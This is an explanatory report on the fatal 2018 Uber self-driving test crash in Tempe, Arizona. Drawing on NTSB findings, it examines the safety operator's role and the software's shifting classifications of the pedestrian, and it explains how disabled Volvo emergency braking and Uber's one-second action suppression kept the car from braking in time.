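# The 2018 Uber Tempe Crash and What the Operator Knew of the Car's Limits

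## What happened in Tempe, and what was the operator there to do?

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber, the ride-hailing company, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over when the software failed, but she did not act in time. Federal investigators ruled out the operator's knowledge of the car's limits as a factor and pointed to distraction. Their finding conflicts with a common account that she did not know those limits, in particular that the software would hold back the brakes in an emergency, so that account needs checking against the record.

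The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published the fullest record of the night, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90 SUV to which Uber had added its own sensors, computers and software. At 9:58 pm it was heading north in the right-hand lane of North Mill Avenue at about the speed limit of 45 mph, and the software had been driving on its own for the previous 19 minutes. Herzberg had left the median and was walking east across the northbound lanes, with the bicycle at her left side. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet further north, and signs on the median prohibited pedestrians from crossing. The road was dry and had street lighting.

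The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had slowed slightly before the impact, which the NTSB attributed to a right turn the software had planned at the next junction, not to any response to her. The operator began to steer left 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked only after it. Herzberg died at the scene. The operator, 44, was unhurt.

### How Uber ran the car

The car belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), a division set up in 2015 to develop self-driving vehicles. Tempe was one of its five test locations. ATG kept 40 of the modified Volvos there and employed 254 vehicle operators, informally called "safety drivers", who sat behind the wheel while the software drove. It used the Tempe centre to test the system and collect data for improving it. ATG had earlier given the public free rides, but it stopped carrying passengers in November 2017.

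The NTSB calls the experimental sensors and software an automated driving system (ADS). While engaged, the ADS changed lanes, overtook slower vehicles, turned, and stopped at lights and stop signs without help. It would engage only on a route that ATG had mapped. On 18 March the car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile loop that included downtown Tempe, which ATG's fleet had already driven about 50,000 times. In this area, ATG barred testing above 45 mph, on highways, and in heavy rain or snow, but it did not restrict testing in the dark.

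To start the ADS the operator pulled up a red knob beside the shift lever and pressed a silver button behind it. From that point ATG's procedures gave her four duties:

- to monitor the road around the car and the working of the ADS;
- to keep her hands hovering above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake pedal;
- to take control in an emergency and avoid a collision;
- to notice anything unusual, outside the car or in the behaviour of the system, and record it.

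According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, from the same investigation, ATG required this hovering in training and whenever the car was driving itself. Hovering for hours is tiring, but ATG had a clear reason to require it, since a hand already over the wheel saves part of a second.

The operator recorded events on a centre-console tablet, which the NTSB calls the human-machine interface (HMI). She could "tag" outside events (such as a stopped school bus), odd actions by the ADS, and equipment faults. While the car was moving, the tablet accepted only tags that took one or two touches. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the operator was also responsible for diagnostic messages on the same screen. These duties created a small conflict, because she had to watch the road but also look now and then at a screen below it. Until autumn 2017, a second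 employee in the passenger seat did the tagging.

In what the software classed as an emergency, ATG expected the operator to intervene only if a collision was truly imminent, not merely because the system had made an error or misidentified an object. She had to judge whether a collision was imminent from what she could see through the windscreen.

Any braking, steering or accelerating by the operator disengaged the ADS at once, as did pushing the red knob back down or unfastening the seat belt. The ADS could also hand back control on its own, such as at the edge of the mapped area or after a fault, and it sounded an alert when it did. This had happened once on the trip, 19 minutes and 25 seconds before the crash. The operator took manual control three seconds after the alert and soon re-engaged the system. The figure of 19 minutes of self-driving is counted from that re-engagement.

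### Why a self-driving car needed a person

Uber intended the operator's job to be temporary. The car industry grades automation on a scale maintained by the engineering body SAE International, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). At Level 3 the system drives, but a person may have to take over when prompted. At Level 4 it drives within a limited area or set of conditions and doesn't need a person to take over. The NTSB judged that Uber intended its system to be Level 4, because ATG was testing it on designated, mapped routes.

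In March 2018 it was nowhere near that, and the NTSB did not fault Uber for having an unfinished system. Developers build an ADS by testing it and correcting the errors they find. But some of this testing takes place on public roads, among people who have not agreed to take part. The NTSB held that a developer must therefore anticipate failures and have several separate safeguards against them, which it calls safety redundancy. An operator who can brake is one such safeguard, and most developers of the time relied on it. By late January 2019 California had approved 62 permits for testing with an operator in the car and one for testing without.

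The operator was a human fallback, someone a system relies on to act when it cannot, as when a sensor is dead, or when its designers have programmed it not to. If a collision could no longer be avoided within the braking limits ATG had set, Uber's ADS was programmed not to brake hard just to soften the impact. ATG's primary countermeasure in an emergency was the operator.

A human fallback has to pay attention and also know, or be able to see, when the machine is not going to act. Someone who watches the road for the whole trip may still brake too late because they expect the car to do it. Automation researchers call this mode confusion, a mistaken belief about what an automated system is doing or will do in its present state. The conditions for it existed in the Tempe car, because Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was on when a person drove and off when the automated driving system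 did. An operator who expected the same braking in both states would have been wrong, and ordinary driving would have given her little chance to find out.

Automation surprise is a related term for the moment when a machine does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something she did expect. The confusion is a false belief that can last for hours without consequence, and the surprise is often the first sign of it.

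Both ideas come largely from the study of airline cockpits. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a report for NASA, Sarter and Woods (1993) examined how pilots dealt with the flight management system, the computer that flies a programmed route. They drew on operational experience and on an experiment that tested how well pilots understood the system and how aware they were of its state.

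One incident on a list compiled by MITRE, an American research organisation, is a good example of the problem. On 8 June 1989 a Boeing 767 was approaching Boston on autopilot when it overshot the localizer, the radio beam that marks the line of the runway. To get back to the beam, the captain switched from approach mode to a mode that steers a chosen heading, disengaged the autopilot, and followed the flight director, a display that guides a pilot who is flying by hand. Because the aircraft had not yet locked on to a second radio beam, which marks the correct slope of descent, the flight director was in a mode that commands a fixed rate of descent, in this case 1,800 feet per minute. The captain apparently had not taken this into account when changing the steering mode. A ground-proximity warning and a call from the tower alerted the crew, who abandoned the landing at about 500 feet.

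Evidence from aviation suggests that a clear display may not cure this. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quotes Boeing research that found pilots miss 30 to 40 percent of mode changes, even though the main flight display marks each one with a temporary green box. It describes the loss of an Airbus A300 during an approach in April 1994 as the accident most often cited for drawing attention to the subject.

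It is less clear how far the Boston case applies to Tempe. The 767's crew were busy flying the aircraft and misunderstood what it was doing. If the operator in Tempe was simply not looking, it may not have mattered whether she understood the car correctly. This difference matters in practice because training people in a system's limits does little to help someone who is looking at something else.

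### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB is independent of the regulators that write safety rules. Congress requires it to investigate transport accidents, determine their probable causes and recommend improvements. A "probable cause" explains why a crash happened, but does not assign blame or determine guilt. US law keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of civil suits for damages.

Companies and public bodies with relevant knowledge join an NTSB investigation as parties, and in this case the parties were Volvo, Uber ATG and the Arizona Department of Transportation. Uber ATG's head of system safety was a member of the group that studied the division's operations. Uber also supplied the recordings from the ADS, on which much of the timeline depends. Investigators could check part of this data against Volvo's own recording modules, and the two agreed where their data on the car's motion overlapped.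 Volvo's modules held nothing about how Uber's software had classified Herzberg, so the investigation relies on Uber's logs for that.

The NTSB published two accounts of the crash. The first, the four-page *Preliminary Report*, came out on 24 May 2018. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Three Takeaways from NTSB's Preliminary Report on the First Fatal Automated Vehicle* (2018) described it as the first official federal report on a crash involving an automated driving system. It shaped early coverage. Fortune (2018), for example, led its story that day with the finding that the car's automatic braking had been disabled. But the preliminary report gave no probable cause, and it opened with a notice that its contents might need correction.

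Some of the NTSB's preliminary findings changed in its final report. In May 2018 the NTSB wrote that the system was not designed to alert the operator when it needed her to brake. The final report established that there was an alert, but that it came a fifth of a second before impact. The preliminary report also recorded the operator's statement that she had been watching the system's interface and that neither of her phones had been in use. For the final report, the NTSB compared that statement with the tablet's data and her phone records, which contradicted it. The final report, which the board adopted on 19 November 2019, therefore takes precedence where the two differ.

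Its determination has several parts. The probable cause was that the operator failed to monitor the road and the ADS, and the NTSB gave the reason for this failure as visual distraction by her personal cell phone throughout the trip. The board then named three contributing failures at Uber ATG:

- its procedures for assessing safety risks were inadequate;
- its oversight of vehicle operators was ineffective;
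- it lacked adequate means of dealing with operators' automation complacency, which is the poor monitoring that tends to set in when an automated system seldom fails.

The NTSB traced all of these to an inadequate safety culture at Uber, meaning the shared values, attitudes and competence that shape how an organisation handles safety. It also found that two factors outside the company contributed to the crash. Herzberg crossed away from a crosswalk while impaired, with methamphetamine in her blood, and the Arizona Department of Transportation did not sufficiently oversee automated vehicle testing.

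The probable cause statement does not mention braking. The NTSB did criticise Uber for using software that would not brake just to soften a crash, and for turning off Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it. It treated both as matters of Uber's risk management and found that they made testing on public roads more dangerous, but it did not name either as a separate cause of this crash. The final report covers the car's design in much more depth than the probable cause suggests.

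The NTSB found that the operator had received training and understood how the automated driving system worked, and it concluded that neither her experience nor her knowledge of the system was a factor in the crash. It also concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had enough time to see Herzberg and either avoid her or reduce the force of the impact.

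## What had the car detected and planned before the impact?

Uber's software tracked Elaine Herzberg for more than four seconds before it predicted that the car might hit her. The sensors detected her when the car was about 350 feet away, which left plenty of room to stop. For most of the remaining time, the software predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel north in the next lane, neither of which would have required the car to brake.

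### From a sensor reading to a change of plan

The car had three main kinds of sensor. A lidar unit on the roof measured distances in every direction, out to a little over 100 metres (328 feet), by timing reflected pulses of laser light. Eight radars measured distances with radio waves, reaching up to 180 metres (591 feet), though at that range each covered only a 20-degree field. Eleven cameras covered the full circle around the car, and their range depended on an object's size and visibility. Uber ATG had recalibrated the sensors five days before the crash.

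The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, describes how the ADS got from these readings to a movement of the car:

1. It tracked each object it detected and calculated the object's heading and speed.
2. It assigned the object a class, which could be vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. To do this it combined data from all three kinds of sensor, ranking some tracking methods above others and giving more weight to recent observations.
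3. It gave the object a goal, based on what things of that class typically do. A vehicle in a travel lane, for example, would generally get the goal of driving along that lane with the traffic.
4. It combined the goal with the object's tracking history, the record of where the object had already been, to generate several possible paths. It updated these as new locations came in.
5. It compared the predicted paths with the car's own planned path. If they crossed, it changed the car's speed or heading, usually gradually.

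The car would therefore slow down for a person only if the software predicted that she would be in its way, even if the sensors had been following her well for several seconds.

### Three rules that hid the crossing

The NTSB said the software could not predict Herzberg's path because it failed to identify her as a pedestrian, did not use her tracking history, and did not include jaywalking as a possible goal. The software's treatment of unknown objects also affected several of the predictions in the timeline.

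**When the ADS reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's tracking history.** It treated the object as new and predicted its path from its current position and the goal associated with the new class. The NTSB does not give Uber's reason for this rule. The rule might make sense if a new class usually meant that the sensors had picked up a different object, but it works badly when the software changes its classification of the same object.

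The ADS assigned no goal to an object it classified as "other" (unknown), because it had no basis for predicting where the object would go. It treated the object's current location as fixed and disregarded the object unless that location was directly in the car's path. An unidentified object moving towards the car's lane from the adjacent lane therefore did not count as a possible obstacle until it reached the car's lane.

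A developer can choose a more cautious default. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) describes a later crash in which a Cruise robotaxi made an emergency stop for an obstacle it had not identified, because the obstacle might have been a vulnerable road user. The comparison is loose, because that obstacle was already in front of the car, where Uber's software would also have counted it. The obstacle was a pedestrian, and Cruise's software had earlier wrongly predicted that this person would be out of the way by the time the car arrived.

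**The software did not assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing.** It could still predict that someone would cross mid-block, but only from their observed velocity and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. ATG had good reason to expect people to cross mid-block, because its operators had encountered such pedestrians on the road and its training prepared operators for them.

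Press coverage often simplified this last rule. McCausland (2019), in *Uber self-driving car in fatal crash did not recognize that pedestrians jaywalk*, quoted an NTSB document that described the car as unable to classify anything as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward Safety* also reported that the car could not recognise all pedestrians. The NTSB's own wording was easy to read this way, because the factual part of its final report gives the missing crosswalk as the reason the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

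In its more careful analysis in the same report, the NTSB wrote that the ADS could detect and identify pedestrians but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking. This fits the design better, since a rule for predicting the paths of pedestrians away from crosswalks would be pointless if the software could never classify anyone there as a pedestrian. But it leaves the misclassification largely unexplained, and the NTSB noted only that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system.

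### The timeline

At the NTSB's request, Uber ATG played back the sensor and motion data from the crash, and investigators used it to build a timeline. The table below follows the version in the final report. It lists only changes, so each class and predicted path applies until the table shows a new one. "Static" means the software predicted the object would not move.

| Seconds from impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path | Planned action or event |
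|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 before | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path | No change |
| 5.2 before | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static; not in the car's path | No change |
| 4.2 before | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Static; not in the car's path | No change |
| 3.9 before | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the left through lane, beside the car's lane | No change |
| 3.8 to 2.7 before | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other (lidar) | Switches between static and the left through lane | At 3.6 seconds, a plan to slow for a right turn |
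| 2.6 before | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Static; not in the car's path | No change |
| 2.5 before | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left through lane | No change |
| 1.5 before | 43.8 | Other (lidar) | Static; partly in the car's path | Steer to the right of the object |
| 1.2 before | 43.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the car's own lane; fully in its path | Steering plan no longer possible; emergency; one-second hold on braking begins |
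| 0.2 before | 40.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the car's own lane; fully in its path | Hold ends; plan for a gradual slowdown; alert sounds |
| 0.02 before | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the steering wheel, which disengages the ADS |
| 0.7 after | 37 | – | – | Operator brakes |

The NTSB's preliminary report gave different figures, putting the first detection at about 6 seconds before impact and the need for emergency braking at 1.3 seconds. It listed the classes in the order unknown object, vehicle, bicycle. The text of the *Vehicle Automation Report* also gives "other" as the first class, but its table gives "vehicle", from the radar. The final report gives "vehicle". The order did not affect the outcome, because neither class led the software to predict a crossing.

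At 5.6 seconds before impact, Herzberg was about 10 feet out from the median, where two left-turn lanes begin to form. The car had just finished speeding up from 35 mph because the speed limit had risen. Its radar detected her and estimated her speed, and the software classified her as a vehicle but predicted no path for her.

The lidar first detected her 5.2 seconds before impact. Judging by its speed, the car was then about 330 feet from the point of impact, close to the edge of the lidar's rated range, so the lidar probably did not miss her for long. The software classified the detection as "other" and treated it as a new object. With no tracking history, it could not determine a velocity, although the radar had estimated a speed 0.4 seconds earlier. It predicted that the object would stay still.

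**At 4.2 seconds before impact**, the software reclassified the pedestrian as a vehicle, which again erased her tracking history, and it again predicted that she would stay still. The classification then held for 0.3 seconds, giving the software a short history to combine with a vehicle's usual goal. At 3.9 seconds, when the car was about 243 feet from the point of impact, the software predicted that she would travel along the left through lane, next to the car's lane.

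Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, the software switched several times between classifying the pedestrian as a vehicle and as "other". At each switch it predicted that the pedestrian would stay still, and whenever the classification held for a moment, it went back to predicting travel along the left lane.

Herzberg walked about 30 feet across the road between first detection and impact, by a rough estimate from the NTSB's measurements. At a steady pace, that is a little under 4 mph, a brisk walk. The northbound road was 51 feet wide at the crash site, and the car's lane was on the right, with a bicycle lane between it and the kerb. At that pace, she would have entered the left through lane nearly 4 seconds before the impact and the car's lane a little over a second before it. A straight line through her first few positions would have run into the car's lane.

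The software classified her as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact. It again lost her tracking history and predicted that she would stay still. At 2.5 seconds, it still classified her as a bicycle but predicted that she would travel along the left through lane.

**At 1.5 seconds before impact**, the software again classified Herzberg as "other". It had no tracking history or goal for her and expected her to stand still. But she was now partly in the car's lane, so the ADS planned a response to her for the first time, steering around her on the right.

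This plan could work only if she stopped, because she was crossing from the car's left to its right, into the gap the software meant to use. The plan remained valid for the next two data points.

At **1.2 seconds before impact**, the software classified her as a bicycle again and placed her fully in the car's path. Its plan from 0.3 seconds earlier was no longer possible, and it registered an emergency. It then held back its own braking for a second, as ATG had designed it to do. The software still had not predicted that she would cross, because it assigned a bicycle in a travel lane the goal of riding with traffic. It predicted that she would move along the car's own lane.

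None of the classifications in the timeline came from the cameras. Herzberg becomes visible only about 2 seconds before the impact in the recordings from both the ADS's forward camera and the separate dashboard camera. The NTSB does not name her late appearance on camera as a reason for the misclassification, but it would mean that the software relied mainly on lidar and radar for most of the approach.

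### Why there was no emergency until 1.2 seconds

ATG defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a faster change in braking than a set limit. The software therefore had to predict a collision before it could identify an emergency. Until 1.5 seconds before the impact it predicted none, because every update placed Herzberg outside the car's path. At 1.5 seconds it predicted that she would be partly in the path, but it also calculated a steering plan that seemed to avoid her, and the emergency began when that plan failed.

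The late prediction also created the emergency, because an earlier one would have called for only moderate braking. At 3.9 seconds, the car was 243 feet away and could have stopped before reaching her by decelerating at roughly 3 metres per second squared, less than half of ATG's limit. At 1.2 seconds, it was about 75 feet away and would have had to decelerate at more than 8 metres per second squared. These rough calculations use the logged speeds and ignore any delay before the brakes act, but the difference is too large for that to matter much.

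In *What's my role?*, a paper on responsibility for AI-based systems, Ryan et al. (2024) stress how the lost tracking history contributed to the failure. They say that each time the software changed Herzberg's class, it lost the information about her path and so could not predict the path correctly. This explanation fits most of the timeline, particularly the second or so in which the class kept flipping between vehicle and "other".

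That explanation fits the period from 2.5 to 1.5 seconds less well. For that whole second, the software classified Herzberg as a bicycle and had a tracking history to work with. She would have moved about 5 feet sideways in that time, but the software kept predicting that the bicycle would ride north along the left lane. It seems to have given more weight to the goal it assigned to bicycles than to a second of contrary movement.

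A history reaching back to the first detection would have shown about four times as much sideways movement, which might have been enough to change the prediction. We can't tell from the published timeline, because the NTSB cautions that it leaves out many factors that path prediction depended on. On this evidence, keeping the history would have helped, but it may not have been enough while the software still assigned her the goals of a car or a cyclist. ATG later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changed and to allow a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block.

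### The slowdown and the missing fault

In the table, the car slows from almost 45 mph four seconds before the impact to about 40 mph just before it. It was slowing for its planned right turn at Curry Road, about 400 feet beyond the crash site, not for the pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the software generated that plan 3.6 seconds before the impact. At that moment it was still switching between classifying the pedestrian as a static object and as a vehicle in the next lane, and it counted neither as being in the car's way.

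The car also slowed only mildly, losing about 3 mph between 1.5 and 0.2 seconds before the impact, a deceleration of around 1 metre per second squared. The software planned only one slowdown because of Herzberg, 0.2 seconds before the impact. The car lost roughly another 1.5 mph after that, but because of a slight communication delay, the data do not show whether the planned slowdown had begun when the operator took the wheel. So the car's response to Herzberg accounts for at most about 1.5 mph of the lost speed, and possibly none.

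The ADS reported no sensor or system failure at any point in the trip, and the NTSB recorded in its preliminary report that all aspects of the system were operating normally, with no diagnostic messages. Meyer (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn't Prevent the Deadly Arizona Pedestrian Crash*, passed on a report that Uber blamed a fault in the software that decides whether to avoid objects. "Fault" is fair if it means that the software did the wrong thing, but it would be a misreading to conclude that something in the car broke.

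The prediction rules worked as ATG had written them. A system fault would have alerted the operator and handed over control, but a wrong classification or a wrong predicted path did not.

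## Which emergency braking was switched off, and why?

Two separate decisions by Uber ATG kept the car from braking hard when its software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. ATG disabled Volvo's collision-avoidance systems whenever the ADS was driving, and it programmed the ADS to hold back hard braking in an emergency. ATG had different reasons for each decision, but press accounts often treated them as one.

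Much of the confusion dates from May 2018, when the NTSB published its preliminary report. Fortune's *Uber Self-Driving Car Saw Pedestrian But Still Didn’t Stop in Fatal Crash* (2018) reported that Uber disabled Volvo's emergency braking to reduce the potential for "erratic behavior". The Los Angeles Times gave the same reason for the lack of emergency braking, then turned to Volvo's factory system without explaining that these were two kinds of braking. In the NTSB's report, the remark about erratic behaviour concerns Uber's software, and the paragraph on Volvo's systems gives no reason for turning them off.

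### Volvo's warning and braking

The XC90 left the factory with City Safety, which combines forward collision warning (FCW) and automatic emergency braking (AEB). FCW alerts the driver to a coming collision, and AEB applies the brakes if the driver does not respond. City Safety could prevent a collision with a slower or stationary vehicle when the difference in speed was no more than 31 mph, and could make the collision less severe when the difference was greater.

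The version of City Safety in the Tempe car also reacted to pedestrians, cyclists and large animals. It did so at up to 43 mph and could cut the car's speed by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist. The car was near that limit, traveling at almost 45 mph four seconds before the impact and 43 mph 1.2 seconds before it, but Volvo's simulations suggest that City Safety would still have prevented the collision or made it much less severe.

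When the operator engaged the ADS, all of Volvo's driver assistance switched off automatically. This included City Safety, lane-keeping, adaptive cruise control and, according to the preliminary report, a function for detecting how alert the driver was. Volvo had given ATG the access it needed to do this. The Volvo module that logs these systems recorded no activity from them on the crash trip, which supports ATG's account.

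Air bags and seat-belt pretensioners stayed on. ATG told the NTSB that every system required by federal safety standards also stayed on, but those standards did not require forward collision warning or automatic emergency braking.

Volvo and ATG gave the NTSB the same two reasons for the shutdown:

- Volvo's radar and ATG's radars used the same frequencies. A radar measures distance by timing the return of its own signal, so a stray signal from another radar could produce a false reading. The companies thought it highly likely that the systems would misinterpret each other's signals.
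- Volvo had not designed the car's brake module to choose between two braking commands. If the ADS asked for gentle braking while Volvo's AEB asked for a hard stop, the module had no rule for which to follow.

These were real engineering problems, but ATG and Volvo solved them after the crash. ATG moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should take priority in which circumstances. When ATG resumed testing on public roads on 20 December 2018, nine months after the crash, FCW and AEB stayed on while the ADS drove.

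The radar and brake-module problems explain why ATG could not simply leave City Safety running in March 2018, but not why it tested at 45 mph on public roads before solving them. Only the radar problem prevented ATG from keeping the warning, since a warning sends no command to the brakes.

The NTSB attributed the shutdown to technical complexities and did not dispute the reasons. It objected that ATG had not fully replaced the functions it switched off. Volvo's AEB would brake to soften a collision it could not prevent, but Uber's software would not. The shutdown therefore left the car with one fewer safeguard, which the NTSB found made testing on public roads riskier. It added that how much this matters depends on the safeguards that remain. In Tempe, these were Uber's own software and one operator.

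### The limits on Uber's own braking

Uber's software could brake, and routinely did so for traffic lights, stop signs and other vehicles, but ATG limited how sharply it could do so. ATG capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or 0.71 times the acceleration due to gravity (g). It also capped jerk, the rate at which braking builds up or falls off, at 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). Police tests found that the car could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that stretch of road, so the deceleration limit was ATG's choice.

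In the NTSB's account, the software applied these limits as follows:

1. If it could avoid a predicted collision within both limits, it changed the car's speed or path to do so.
2. If avoiding the collision would take braking beyond either limit, it treated the situation as an emergency and began what ATG called action suppression. For one second it held back its planned braking while it checked that the hazard was real and calculated another path. The operator could take over during this second.
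3. If the hazard had gone by the end of the second, or had turned out to be false, the software dropped the emergency manoeuvre.
4. If the hazard remained and the car could now avoid it within the limits, the software braked, up to the maximum they allowed.
5. If the hazard remained and the car could not avoid it within the limits, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It did not use its maximum braking just to reduce the speed of impact, which is known as mitigation braking.

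The software could brake hard after the hold only if something had changed in the meantime, for example if a pedestrian had stepped partly clear or a vehicle ahead had sped up. An emergency, by definition, needed more braking than the limits allowed, and a car that keeps approaching for another second needs even more because it has less room.

The preliminary report summarised all this by stating that emergency braking manoeuvres were "not enabled" under computer control. It did not mention the one-second hold or the chance of braking after it, and it gave the emergency threshold as 6.5 m/s² instead of 7. Claims Journal (2018) went further and wrongly reported that the car wasn't programmed to stop for obstructions in its path. The software could brake for an obstacle at up to 0.71 g if it recognised the danger early enough. The preliminary report's "not enabled" was still close to correct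 as a description of what happened in a true emergency.

### What the limits meant in Tempe

The logged speeds allow a rough check of the software's decision. At 1.2 seconds before the impact, the car was doing 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second) and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Braking at a steady 7 m/s², it needed roughly 27 metres to stop (the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration), about 5 metres more than it had.

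That figure assumes that the brakes reach 7 m/s² at once, but the jerk limit prevented that. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², and the car had only 1.2 seconds left. Including the build-up, it needed about 40 metres to stop. Braking at the full 0.92 g would have stopped it in about 21 metres, just inside the distance available, but only if the brakes had reached full force instantly, which real brakes can't do. By then, braking could realistically only have slowed the car before it hit Herzberg.

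During the hold, the car covered almost 19 metres. When the hold ended, the car was travelling at 40.5 mph and was less than 4 metres from the point of impact. The software again calculated that it could not avoid the collision within its limits, so with 0.2 seconds left it planned only a gradual slowdown.

Dropping just one of the two rules would have made little difference to the braking. Without the hold, the software would still have classified the collision as unavoidable 1.2 seconds before impact and slowed the car gradually. If only the rule against mitigation braking had been dropped, the car would have braked hard for just the last 0.2 seconds, which could have cut its speed by about 3 mph at most.

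More generally, the rules made the car brake least in the most dangerous situations. Suppose the car is doing 43 mph and a pedestrian is standing in its lane, with no room to steer around them. If the software recognises the danger at 45 metres, the car can stop within its braking limits, so it brakes immediately and stops in time. At 35 metres it can't stop within those limits, so the software waits for a second while the car covers 19 metres. The software then calculates that the collision is unavoidable and starts a gradual slowdown, and the car hits the pedestrian at close to its original speed. If the car had braked within its limits from the start, it would have hit them at about 18 mph.

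This example assumes the software applied both limits exactly as the NTSB describes them. The precise distances could differ in practice, but the sudden drop from full braking to almost none comes from the rules.

### Were false alarms a good enough reason?

ATG told the NTSB that it introduced action suppression because it was concerned about false alarms, in which the software might detect a hazard that did not exist and make the car perform an extreme manoeuvre. On a 45 mph road, a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind.

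The concern was reasonable because the software was unreliable. In Tempe it reclassified one woman several times in about four seconds. Business Insider reported in 2018 that the software sometimes mistook the shadows of tree branches for objects. It had interviewed seven current and former employees of the division and seen internal emails. One engineer said the cars would then do something stupid, such as stopping. An Uber spokesperson denied that the cars stopped for shadows and said they stopped for actual branches in the road.

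Business Insider also quoted an email from late 2017 in which several ATG engineers said they were turning off the car's ability to make emergency manoeuvres, such as hard braking or swerving. They wrote that these were risky if the operator didn't take over in time and other drivers weren't attentive, so it was "better to suppress plans with emergency actions in online operation". The wording is similar to "action suppression", so this was probably the same measure or an early version of it.

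The email's concern is that the operator will be too slow to correct a false alarm, yet its argument relies on her to deal with every real emergency. This is partly defensible, because an operator who is watching can often see a real pedestrian several seconds ahead, whereas a false alarm gives her no warning. She might therefore be too slow for a false alarm but quick enough for a real hazard. But that defense works only if she is watching, and if she wasn't, the design had no other safeguard in an emergency.

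Some employees suspected that comfort also played a part. Two days before the email, a member of ATG's product team had sent out a document allowing only one "bad experience" per ride in a planned year-end demonstration. Managers were also preparing a demonstration ride for Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. Matousek and Bort reported in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* that emergency braking was turned off partly to impress him, though they did not distinguish Uber's braking from Volvo's.

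The timing suggests that Uber wanted a smoother ride, but the reason stated in the email is safety, and most of the claims about motive come from unnamed employees. Uber may have had both motives, since gentler braking would also have made the ride smoother.

**The fleet's crash record.** ATG's records give some idea of how often other drivers ran into its cars. Between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the Tempe crash, the test cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves:

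| What happened | Number |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the test car from behind | 25 |
| Another vehicle sideswiped the test car | 8 |
| The test car hit a bent bollard that was partly in its lane | 1 |
| The operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car | 1 |
| A passing pedestrian damaged a stopped test car | 2 |

Two-thirds of these were rear-end crashes, but they do not clearly support ATG's concern, because the NTSB does not attribute any of them to false braking, and drivers also run into cars that have stopped properly at a red light. The NTSB also does not give the fleet's mileage or a comparable figure for ordinary cars. If the hold dates from late 2017, most of the period came before it, and a comparison of rear-end crashes before and after would have been informative, but the NTSB gives only the totals.

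The record may also understate the fleet's problems. *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018; the crash was in March) described a leaked email that Robbie Miller, who ran Uber's self-driving truck operations, reportedly sent to senior managers days before Herzberg's death. Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because the operator or the technology behaved poorly, and that in February 2018 a car was damaged nearly every other day.

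That would be about 14 cases of damage in one month, compared with 37 crashes and incidents in about a year and a half in ATG's records. Some of the gap may arise because ATG counted only cars that were driving themselves, while Miller may have included manual driving and minor scrapes. His description is still hard to reconcile with ATG's records, in which nearly all the collisions were other vehicles hitting ATG's cars.

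After the crash, ATG shortened the hold in stages, tested the effect, and then removed it. It also allowed mitigation braking and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, which lets braking reach 7 m/s² in about a third of a second. ATG told the NTSB that these changes had not increased false alarms or hard braking for nonexistent hazards.

This is better evidence than the crash record, but it comes from ATG itself and from testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, after ATG had improved the software in other ways. It doesn't show that ATG could safely have dropped the hold at 45 mph in March 2018, but it does suggest that ATG could have tested at lower speeds until it trusted the software to brake in an emergency.

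The NTSB accepted part of ATG's case, writing that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre may be reasonable from a technical perspective because a system still in development will make errors such as false alarms. It was more concerned that ATG combined this suppression with a design that did not brake hard when braking could only make a crash less severe. It found that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable increased the safety risks of testing on public roads.

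The false-alarm argument is weakest for this second rule. The hold was meant to give the software time to check whether the hazard was real. A hazard still detected a second later was less likely to be a false alarm, yet that was when the software ruled out hard braking.

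## What did the car tell the operator, and how long did she have?

The car gave the operator only one signal about Elaine Herzberg, a sound 0.2 seconds before the impact, which was too late to be a useful warning. The operator had looked up about a second before the impact, so when she took the wheel she was almost certainly reacting to what she saw and not to the sound.

### The alert and the silent second

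When the software detected the emergency, it held off braking for one second without alerting the operator. ATG expected her to take over during that second if necessary, but she could do so only if she had already seen the danger herself.

The alert sounded only when the hold ended. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, it indicated that a controlled slowdown was starting. That is a strange message for someone who needs to brake hard at once, because an operator who recognised the sound immediately might have thought the car was dealing with the problem.

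In the NTSB's account, no other outcome of the hold triggered an alert, so ATG had reserved the alert for collisions that the software could no longer prevent. The operator might still have prevented some of these, because she could brake harder than ATG allowed the software to, but during the hold the car had already covered most of the distance in which braking could help.

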